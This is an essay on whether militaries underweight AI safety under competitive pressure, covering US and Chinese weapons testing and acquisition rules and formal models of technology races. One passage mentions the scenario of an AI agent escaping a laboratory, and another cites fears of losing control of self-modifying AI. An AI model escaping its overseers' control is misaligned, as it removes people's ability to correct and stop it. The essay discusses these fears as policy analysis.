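# Why militaries may underweight AI safety relative to technological advantage, and whether bureaucratic testing can offset it

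## The argument and the institutions it concerns

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search surveillance images, help steer drones and shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. An AI-enabled system is one in which a model that has learned from data performs at least one function. Such models can fail badly in conditions unlike those in their training data, and a failure in a weapon can kill people nobody meant to harm. It is disputed whether military organisations give that danger enough weight. Most of the public evidence comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.

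The first half of the argument is that militaries underweight safety, meaning they accept more accident risk than their own aims would justify if they counted every harm. Competition pushes them to do this because the side that fields a useful technology first gains an advantage in the next fight, and defeat is bad enough to make most other losses look small. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published a version of this argument, in which war rewards even marginal advantages, so militaries prepare for the worst case, and uncertainty about what AI can do makes them value quick adoption even more.

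Familiarity with accidents may also lead militaries to underweight AI safety. They lose people, vehicles and aircraft in peacetime training, and may come to accept a few more losses from a new kind of software as a normal part of staying ready. But this experience could also make them more careful, since services that have had fatal accidents also have accident investigators, safety officers and the authority to ground a fleet. Familiarity with accidents therefore supports the argument less strongly than competition does, at least until there is a particular case of officers discounting deaths they could have prevented.

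The second half of the argument is that bureaucratic testing may offset the pressure to put technological advantage ahead of safety. Defence organisations buy equipment slowly, through formal tests, certificates and signatures, any of which can hold up a system that is not ready. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, who assess the most expensive weapon programmes for Congress every year, found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed delivery, and that "slow, linear development" remained the status quo. But a slow process is not necessarily a careful one, since a budget dispute can delay a programme by two years without revealing anything about whether its software is safe. For the correction to work, somebody has to use the time to look for faults, and has to be able to refuse leaders who feel the pressure of competition.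 *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) charges that this resistance is already weakening, and that talk of an AI arms race against China is being used as an excuse to discard risk thresholds that defence engineers have relied on for decades.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in a 2023 TIME profile that he worried about accidents with weaponised AI. He admitted that this was a minority view among his peers because "the national-security establishment tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors." In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, even though their rivalry does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race.

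The remark is one man's impression, though he has worked inside the institution. It also doesn't show that militaries underweight safety, since a defence ministry might be right to put staying ahead first. Scharre's own account is more mixed than the quotation suggests. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he said that militaries are often very conservative about changes of this kind and that senior US officers had a healthy scepticism towards the machines. He also thought that competition could force them to go faster whether or not they were comfortable with it.

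People who work on AI safety often have a different worry, which is that alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend) will fail. They have argued over whether it would help if senior US military scientists and planners came to share this worry. Supporters point to the size of the defence budget and officers' standing with the public. They add that officials who took the danger seriously might be more careful about advancing the technology. Sceptics answer that a clumsy briefing could turn the civil service against the idea for years, and that a big government programme might produce more noise than research. Some add that rivals who know what Washington fears can use that fear as leverage in negotiations.

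Efforts to persuade security specialists had made little progress by the time of Scharre's interview. He said that specialists who will spend days gaming out a nuclear war respond to the story of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory by telling him he watches too many films. According to Scharre, they said the same about drone swarms fifteen years earlier and now take those seriously. But even an official who is persuaded still has a rival to match and a delivery date to meet, so the incentives need to be examined separately.

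### Telling underweighting from ordinary risk

A commander who uses an imperfect weapon to save a position from collapse may be making a good decision. A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a decision begins to underweight safety.

Suppose an officer can field a drone-interception system now or wait six months while testers look for faults. Fielding it early is worth 60 points, on a scale of whatever the organisation values, but adds a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident that the extra testing would have prevented. On the same scale, the accident would do 300 points of harm to the officer's own unit and 200 to other units and later commanders, who would inherit a grounded system and crews who no longer trust it. It would also do 150 points of harm to allied troops nearby and 250 to civilians. Fielding early makes sense when the benefit exceeds the chance of an accident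 multiplied by the harm it would do.

| Whose losses the officer counts | Cost of an accident | Expected loss at 10% | Net value of fielding early | Highest acceptable chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit | 300 | 30 | +30 | 20% |
| Also other units and later commanders | 500 | 50 | +10 | 12% |
| Also allies | 650 | 65 | −5 | 9.2% |
| Also civilians | 900 | 90 | −30 | 6.7% |

An officer who counts only the unit's own losses fields the system, and would do so at any accident risk up to 20 per cent. Counting allies' losses as well changes the decision, and when everyone's losses are counted, the organisation should tolerate a risk of no more than 6.7 per cent. The gap between those two limits is the underweighting. The officer is not reckless and calculates correctly, but omits harms to people outside the unit. Those harms count here only because the organisation itself professes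 to care about civilians, allies and its own future strength, not because an outsider thinks it should.

If the military faced the same choice in a war, six months without the system would leave a city open to attack, and the benefit of having it early would be 150. The full expected loss would still be 90, so fielding early would be right despite a one-in-ten chance of a terrible accident. An accident therefore does not by itself prove that a military underweighted safety. An investigator has to ask what the decision-makers knew and whose losses they counted.

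Misjudging the probability or the benefit can lead to the same bad decision. An officer who counts all the potential harm but puts its probability at 4 per cent when it is really 10 will expect a loss of 36 and go ahead. One who fears that a rival is close behind may overestimate the benefit, and theorists have built formal models of how that fear affects safety in technology races. Testing can correct the probability estimate but cannot add the harm an officer leaves out, so the decision has to rest with someone who is also accountable for the effects on allies, civilians and the next commander.

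Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster in speech* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said the department was open to buying "the 85% solution" and improving it over time. He twice repeated that it wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade-off may well be sound if acquisition risk means the risk of wasting money on a project that fails. It looks less sound for faults that survive into service, because they add to the operational risk faced by the troops who use the system.

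The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published a defence of the general bet, on the ground that falling behind is now a far greater danger than overspending. The defence included a warning that reform will fail if it undermines the tests that show whether new equipment works. Members of Congress also had reservations. In a January 2026 report on the defence spending bill, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*, they asked the department to consider speed alongside "cost, performance, lethality, and scalability", a list that does not include accident risk.

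### Safety, security and the ethics of force

Safety means freedom from unintended harm, whether the system fails or people misjudge it. Safety fails, for example, when an image classifier mistakes a rake for a rifle and an operator who trusts it opens fire. Security means resistance to deliberate interference, and it fails if the classifier makes that mistake because an enemy planted false examples in its training data. The Pentagon has separate test rules for part of the security problem, including the Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (February 2026).

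Suppose instead that the classifier is right and the man does hold a rifle. Scharre, who gave the rake and rifle example in his interview, pointed out that civilians in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves and bandits, so only context can show whether the man is a combatant. Whether anyone may shoot him is a question of law and ethics that even a perfectly reliable weapon would not settle. Critics often raise this question alongside complaints about reliability. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* points to a lack of evidence that military AI complies with either human rights law or "rudimentary safety engineering principles". Good tests could answer the engineering complaint but only inform the legal argument.

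### From requirement to upgrade

Acquisition is the process by which a military specifies, pays for, develops, tests and accepts equipment and software. In the United States, several officials can stop a weapon before it reaches the troops, and some can grant a waiver, which is official permission to skip a requirement.

A weapon begins as a requirement, a statement of what it must do. Officers in the service that wants the weapon draft the requirement, and senior officers can stop the project by declining to approve it. The joint procedure for handling requirements is changing. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a memorandum that begins to dismantle the old procedure, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. AFACPO, a site that follows acquisition policy, lists a Joint Force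 Requirements Process as its replacement. Under either procedure, the officers who write the requirement can amend it or leave things out. If they set a range and a speed but no limit on how often the weapon may mistake a friend for an enemy, testers later have no agreed figure to hold the maker to.

The contract comes next. For a major weapon, a senior acquisition official must approve entry into development, a decision known as Milestone B, and can stop the programme by refusing. Congress can also stop it by withholding money. The programme manager, who runs the project day to day, uses a master plan for all testing and updates it through to the decision on full production, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Meanwhile, the contractor's engineers decide how the software will work. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that critical safety decisions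 are made in this early phase, and faults earlier research on military accidents for looking only at what happens after fielding.

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, requires live-fire tests of certain weapons and vehicles, such as shooting at an armoured vehicle to see how well it protects its crew. The Secretary of Defense may waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. This certification normally comes before Milestone B, when engineers have not yet built much. The president may suspend the requirement in time of war or mobilisation.

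Developmental testing runs alongside design. Engineers check the system against its specification and look for faults while they can still correct them cheaply. The programme manager can halt work on bad results, and the acquisition official can refuse Milestone C, the decision to enter production. Both are also responsible for delivering the weapon, and under the U.S. Code the Pentagon's independent test director may only advise at this stage. Because the manager also drafts the test plan, the plan may omit a developmental test without anyone granting a formal waiver.

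In operational testing, ordinary military users take over from the engineers. The law defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" that determines whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical troops. A targeting aid might meet its specification by identifying 98 of 100 vehicles on an engineer's range, but a tired crew working through dust and jamming might misread its display or stop checking its answers. Only an operational test would reveal those problems. Even so, nobody knows in peacetime what an enemy will do, and Scharre would expect systems to be less capable in war than in tests.

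Congress bars full-scale production of a major weapon until operational testing is complete and the independent director has reported. The relevant section of the U.S. Code contains no waiver of the test itself. The director can delay a test by refusing to approve its plan, but the department may go ahead with production even after an unfavourable report, once the secretary and Congress have received it.

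Fielding a system, which means giving it to the units that will use it, need not wait for any of this, because the legal bar applies to full production. If the department decides to use a major weapon sooner, the director must report as soon as practicable after that decision, by which time troops may already have the weapon. Smaller programmes fall outside the rule, and defence acquisition systems also allow fast-tracked or classified routes, according to Lawfare. If testers have found a hazard and nobody has removed it, the remaining step is risk acceptance, a formal decision by a named official to use the system anyway. The official can refuse, and a commander can decline to put the system into service.

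Software keeps changing after a weapon is fielded. The service that owns the weapon can hold back an upgrade or withdraw the weapon from use, but the law does not require new tests for every change. The live-fire rules apply again only if the secretary determines that an upgrade is likely to significantly affect how well a protected system survives attack or how lethal a munition is. An update that made an air-defence system more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile might meet neither condition. This gap is worse for AI-enabled systems, because retraining a model on new data can change its behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect, while the test report still describes the old model.

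## How fear of falling behind lowers safety

A military can test its own systems carefully and still suffer from a rival's mistakes. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made this argument to American security officials in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security. He accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority over any potential enemy, but wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security." Technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are new, complex and opaque, and they interact with one another. He expected them to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects (behaviours nobody designed that appear only when systems interact). He concluded that the American security establishment would sometimes lose control of what it had created.

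Superior weapons may deter attacks, but they don't prevent accidents. Rivals also soon copy or steal technologies that give an advantage, as they did with the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft. Danzig expected many of these rivals to have safety standards "less ambitious and less well funded" than America's. A pathogen or computer virus that one of them releases by accident can spread to countries that took every precaution. He therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he urged the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents too.

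In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), Danzig said nuclear weapons were easier to control because they cannot copy themselves or rewrite their own code. He also had little faith in the usual safeguard of giving a person the final say over each use of force. If an officer's only view of a target comes from a computer, the officer cannot check it independently.

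Danzig's evidence was mostly analogy. Breaking Defense drew on his work to describe two nuclear bombs that accidentally fell on North Carolina without detonating, and a test at Bikini Atoll that exceeded its predicted yield and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. Such cases show that even a well-funded organisation can have accidents with technology it only partly understands. They don't show how often AI would cause accidents, and Danzig said that nobody could estimate the risk reliably. They also don't show whether competition makes an organisation less careful, a question researchers have studied with formal models of technology races.

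### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, µ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

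A team receives 1 if it wins with an AI that works, and 1 minus its enmity, *e*, if a rival does. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But either can do better by cutting its safety level by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, which adds about 0.0067 to its expected payoff. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005.

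The other team makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and at a safety level of 0.75 a further cut loses a team as much as it gains. (With *n* teams, this level is µ ÷ *en*, up to a maximum of 1.) Each team still has an even chance of winning, but there is now a 25 per cent chance of disaster and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.375. Unlike the officer with the drone-interception system, who left out a downside, both teams calculated correctly, yet they still ended up with more risk than either wanted.

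More information can make two competing teams less safe. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, because a weak team must take risks to have a chance of winning. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team lowers its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. It would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, so the extra danger does not change who wins. With a lead of 1 or more, it could choose complete safety without risking defeat.

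The table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with the same ceiling of 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

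Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case here. Extra teams increase it, but they can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. With a capability ceiling of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

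Armstrong and colleagues did not work through the case of a strict test office that holds one team to complete safety, but the results can be calculated from their model's payoffs. The figures here are for two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability. If the second team knows that the first must be completely safe, its own best safety level rises from 0.75 to about 0.90, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. The first team wins only 44 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.44. If the second team does not know about the restriction and stays at 0.75, the first team's expected payoff falls to 0.35. So strict testing benefits the side that adopts it when the rival can see it and believes it will last.

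These percentages are not forecasts for military AI, because the model assumes one race, one prize, and a disaster that destroys everything of value for both sides. Those assumptions may suit the first extremely powerful AI, but not a targeting aid that fires at the wrong vehicle, because the war continues afterwards and engineers can try to repair the fault. The model shows how a race can push careful organisations into taking risks they would rather avoid. The strength of that pressure depends on how much they gain from a small lead.

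### When the leader can still lose

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with one that allows for luck, and applies it to two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. A number called decisiveness measures how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

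A less decisive race is usually safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners. Luck also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that level. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, though few defence ministries are likely to know nothing about their own capabilities.

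They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both states may run dangerous tests or field dangerous systems, which brings the model closer to Danzig's concern about careless rivals. The more the loser's safety matters, the less each state invests in its own, because its precautions protect it less. In the two-team example, with no information and no luck, giving both sides' precautions equal weight cuts the chosen safety level from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the chance of disaster from 25 to about 63 per cent.

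In other models, the side that is behind doesn't always take more risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Secrecy doesn't always improve safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safer pace.

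There is little evidence about real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game about AI development. In each round, players could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe option paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

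The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also appeared to encourage unsafe choices, as the title claims, but this effect was only narrowly statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The game is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that they take more risks when they fall behind. It is also weak evidence of how people treat risks to others, because unsafe players endangered only themselves.

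### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre's objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* rests on Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires rivals to increase their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year in real terms, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year. This was about 0.7 per cent of its budget, so doubling it would have added less than 1 per cent to total defence spending.

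In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre rounded AI's share of the defence budget to about 1 per cent and said that AI was "not even a priority", despite what senior leaders claimed. The estimate is several years old, and AI spending is hard to count because AI is part of so many other purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. A low budget share therefore shows that there was no arms race in Wallace's sense, but it doesn't show how much pressure officials felt to put AI into service quickly.

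Scharre instead sees militaries as competing to adopt AI. He suggested that leading American AI laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while the US military was perhaps five or ten years behind the best available AI. A laboratory's short lead then matters much less than which military learns to use the technology well. If he is right, the race is less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, and both sides should have less reason to sacrifice safety. Militaries can still face short, decisive races within this broader competition, such as a race to field a defence against a new enemy drone before the next offensive.

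Scharre warns that leaders may cut testing short if they believe they are in a race, even if they are not. When one state arms to protect itself, its rivals may feel less secure and arm in response, a pattern international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Scharre therefore wants governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" and to tell each other more about how they test AI. The two-team calculation supports the second recommendation, because strict testing benefited the side that adopted it only when the other side knew about it.

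The missile race of the 1950s is evidence that false beliefs about a rival can drive military decisions for years. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force believed by 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. When American officials discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Yet by 1965 the American force had grown to more than 1,000, so the fear of being behind cannot explain all of the build-up. The episode also doesn't show that engineers skipped safety tests, so it supports only part of Scharre's claim.

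The race to build an atomic bomb offers more direct evidence about safety, though it too is mixed, because fear of a rival limited scientists' caution without removing it. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But the scientists examined the danger before the first test and found it improbable, although Teller and his colleagues remained worried.

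American officials have continued to say things that could encourage haste. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition official, wrote that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins". Scharre has also worried that the Chinese military might accept more risk because it feels behind.

### Slow militaries and commanders who want reliable weapons

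Some people familiar with defence bureaucracies would say the danger is instead that militaries adopt new technology too slowly. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that procurement rules make it hard for new suppliers to enter, commanders need time to learn how to use new equipment, and many soldiers and airmen are attached to their traditional roles. US Air Force drone crews, for example, work on the ground but wear flight suits and call themselves pilots. The Army, which cares less about that title, calls its crews operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier. Such reluctance can keep faulty systems out of service, but also systems that would save lives.

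Delay doesn't guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that production began before the first test flight. Frank Kendall later called that decision "acquisition malpractice" while he was the Pentagon's top acquisition official. Because production started so early, any fault found in flight would also have to be fixed in aircraft already on the production line.

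The F-35 case isn't evidence, though, that competition with another country caused the haste, because funding deadlines and production schedules can have the same effect. Any large programme may cut some tests, so an official who wants to know whether rivalry is reducing safety has to compare decisions made with and without a nearby rival.

A harder argument to answer is that military users want reliable weapons, because soldiers depend on their equipment to stay alive and a weapon that fails in battle gives them no advantage. Scharre agrees that militaries have strong institutional reasons to demand robust systems. They often accept equipment that is heavier or harder to use than the civilian equivalent because it survives rough conditions. This challenges a basic assumption of the race models, that every gain in safety reduces performance. If reliability is part of performance, a military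 that wants to win should demand it.

That argument works best for faults that users can see and that hurt them directly. A crew will soon reject a drone that often crashes on take-off. It may not notice a rare error in identifying targets, especially if testers never reproduced the conditions that cause it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that people who see a machine do one task well often assume it can do a closely related one. He pointed to drivers who watched a car stay in its lane, trusted it to avoid obstacles and died when it hit one. A commander who wants a reliable weapon can similarly be wrong in believing the current one is reliable.

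Officials can deceive themselves in the same way. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that institutional pressures may distort an organisation's view of risk, which researchers have cited as a cause of the 1986 explosion of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Good tests can correct such errors, but a 2019 assessment by the research organisation RAND, cited by Scharre, found the Pentagon's AI testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". That assessment is several years old, but it shows that the Pentagon, though it wanted reliable AI, did not yet have an adequate way to check for it.

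Users' interest in reliability also does little to protect anyone else. A commander, like the officer with the drone-interception system, may be satisfied with a weapon that works for the unit even if it puts allies or civilians at risk.

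## China's military: does the side that feels behind take more risk?

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre suggested two reasons why China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) might field less reliable AI than the US military. The PLA feels behind and may take more risks to catch up. Orders from the top may also override bad test results, so if Xi Jinping tells officers to deploy a drone, they may do so even though they know it often fails. Scharre presented this as a worry and gave no example of it happening. He contrasted it with "pretty robust" American procedures for testing new weapons, but the 2019 RAND assessment he cited elsewhere was far less favorable about the Pentagon's AI tests.

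Leaders who feel behind may understand a risk and decide it is worth taking. But if officers are afraid to pass on bad news, the leaders don't know what risk they are taking, and nobody has weighed it against the benefit.

Scharre got a different impression from the serving and former Chinese officers he had met, who wanted to adopt AI but expected it to make mistakes. They wanted people to supervise it, a role that translators sometimes render as being "above the loop". He doubted the argument, which he had heard in Washington, that China will automate its forces more readily because an authoritarian government does not trust its own people. Officers who talk to American researchers may be more cautious than their colleagues, or more diplomatic. But Xi has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons, agreeing with President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use them.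 Scharre considered that agreement significant, though he could not say how either side would verify it.

China's centralised decision-making could make the PLA either slower to adopt AI or more reckless with it. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that centralisation may stop the PLA from making full use of AI that advises commanders. Leaders who want to make every important decision themselves have little reason to hand some of them to a machine. But once those leaders have ordered a system into service, centralisation makes it harder for a subordinate to object.

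### What Chinese specialists write about AI

The most detailed public evidence comes from Chinese military journals. Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 were by writers who had different affiliations or gave none.

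Most of these authors believed the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers', though Bresnick thought this might be an exaggeration. Many also saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, as Xi and senior officers had been urging since 2017. Stokes (2024) reports in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that leaders in Beijing consider modernisation necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare. Scharre is therefore right that many people in and around the PLA feel behind.

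They were still concerned about reliability. Some wrote that AI could not distinguish combatants from civilians, or that models trained on too little data would fail in unfamiliar conditions. Others worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They feared that untrustworthy systems would kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or start a war by mistake, and at least one author urged caution in using military AI. They also argued that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all.

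Even so, most of the authors appeared to favour developing these weapons, because success would give the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. Some of their proposals could also increase the risk of accidents. Several authors wanted to make drones more autonomous so that they would keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, but this would give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Others wanted to train models on small samples, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades and has little combat data. The PLA has data from exercises, but the authors warned that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. A model that performs well in an exercise may therefore behave differently in a war.

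The articles have limits as evidence. Their authors may not know about secret projects, and those who do are unlikely to write about them. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. This may overstate the problems, since an engineer who asks for a better test range does not necessarily think the present one is bad. Self-censorship would understate them. Deliberate deception is less likely because the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists. The articles show that people close to the PLA understand the dangers of unreliable AI, but Bresnick does not claim that these people influence the PLA's decisions, and the articles do not show that a commander would wait for a better system.

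### Chinese testing and who can refuse a weapon

Chinese specialists worried openly about how the PLA would test AI. They complained that testing was expensive and lacked standards, and that some tests were dangerous. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some specialists wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and special facilities for uncrewed vehicles. Others wanted manufacturers to test each component before anyone tested the whole system, because a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm. Bresnick ranks the lack of robust standards and testing among the most serious obstacles these specialists described.

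However, the PLA has long-established rules for testing other equipment. The PLA General Armament Department's *Quality management requirements of large scale test* (2004), which replaced a 1992 version, requires test teams to analyse the cause of a problem, correct it and check that the correction worked. Missile and aircraft manufacturers, a PLA unit and a satellite launch centre helped draft the standard.

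Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics has a stricter procedure for its military projects. Its *试验控制通用要求* (general requirements for controlling tests, 2018) requires engineers to do five things before closing a technical fault: locate it, explain how it arises, reproduce it, fix it effectively and look for similar faults elsewhere. For management failures, a second list includes establishing who was responsible and dealing with them severely.

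These conditions would be hard to meet for an AI-enabled system. An engineer can trace a broken bracket to a bad weld, but often cannot explain why a neural network mistook one vehicle for another. Applying the rule strictly would keep many faulty models out of service, but testers who applied it loosely could retrain a model until it passed the test it had failed and call the fault closed. Fear of punishment might also keep people from reporting faults.

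PLA researchers have also pressed for more realistic tests. Wang (2019) reviewed how foreign militaries test electronic-warfare equipment in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* and argued that only realistic battlefield conditions could show how well it worked. He recommended better rules, management, facilities and training for testers. Three years later Xi approved 56 articles of regulations on testing and assessing military equipment, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). The Press Trust of India's *Chinese president Xi Jinping orders combat testing of military equipment* describes the new approach as combat-oriented. The regulations were approved near the end of the period Bresnick studied, so some of the complaints he collected may describe an older system.

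The new rules also gave the PLA more power over manufacturers. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Chan in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* that their main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision, "because they are the weapon consumers". This should help when a company wants to sell a weapon that doesn't work, but it offers less protection when the PLA's own leaders want the weapon. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so a tester who refused a system Xi had demanded would be defying the head of their own chain of command. The Pentagon's test director, by contrast, also reports to Congress.

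Chinese officials have asked for both speed and quality in military procurement. Global Times (2021), a state-run newspaper, reported that new procurement rules contained measures to "generate combat capabilities rapidly". Rules on supervising procurement contracts followed in March 2022, and Grevatt (2022) cites official claims that they would improve both quality and efficiency. The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023) is a new standard that replaces two from 2006. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) describes further rules that cover quality control, acceptance and safety while calling for efficiency and low costs. These demands conflict when a test shows that a weapon needs another year of work. How officials respond in such cases would be the best evidence for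 or against Scharre's conjecture, but the published rules don't show this.

Standards for AI are newer. CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) addresses part of the gap described by the authors Bresnick cites, but it comes from a learned society, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, and is not a military standard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, still found bottlenecks in adapting the technology to the battlefield.

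Simulation may help the PLA test more, but it may also tempt the PLA to do fewer live tests. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (2024), Zhong, Zhang and Wu, who work for a PLA unit, built digital models of terrain and other conditions and used them to test a piece of equipment. They found this quicker and cheaper than testing the real equipment. Testers could use the savings to try thousands of extra situations, including some too dangerous to stage. But a simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought to include, so it cannot safely replace live tests of a system that may fail in unexpected ways.

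### Whether the PLA accepts more risk

To compare the two militaries, a researcher would need to know how often their AI-enabled systems fail, what testers told commanders, and how often commanders went ahead anyway. China keeps most of this secret, but CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's published requests to suppliers as "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities in space, cyber operations and psychological warfare. Outsiders can therefore learn more about what the PLA wants to buy than about whether its purchases work.

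Fraud cases and accidents are hard to interpret, so they can't easily replace the missing records. An inspector who takes a bribe to pass a defective part makes a weapon less safe, but the bribe doesn't show that commanders accepted the danger because they feared the United States. A crash is also weak evidence unless investigators know how many similar flights succeeded. A military that hides its accidents may look safer than one that publishes them, though a single leaked accident may make it look less safe than it is.

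Feeling behind also doesn't force a military to field unreliable weapons. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, concludes that China cannot soon reverse its disadvantage in military AI, but that the PLA can compensate by concentrating on certain kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new ways. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* wrote that China wants to be a "first mover (or close follower)" in generative AI on the battlefield, and a close follower can let its rival discover the faults first. The formal models of technology races also disagree about whether the side that is behind takes more risk.

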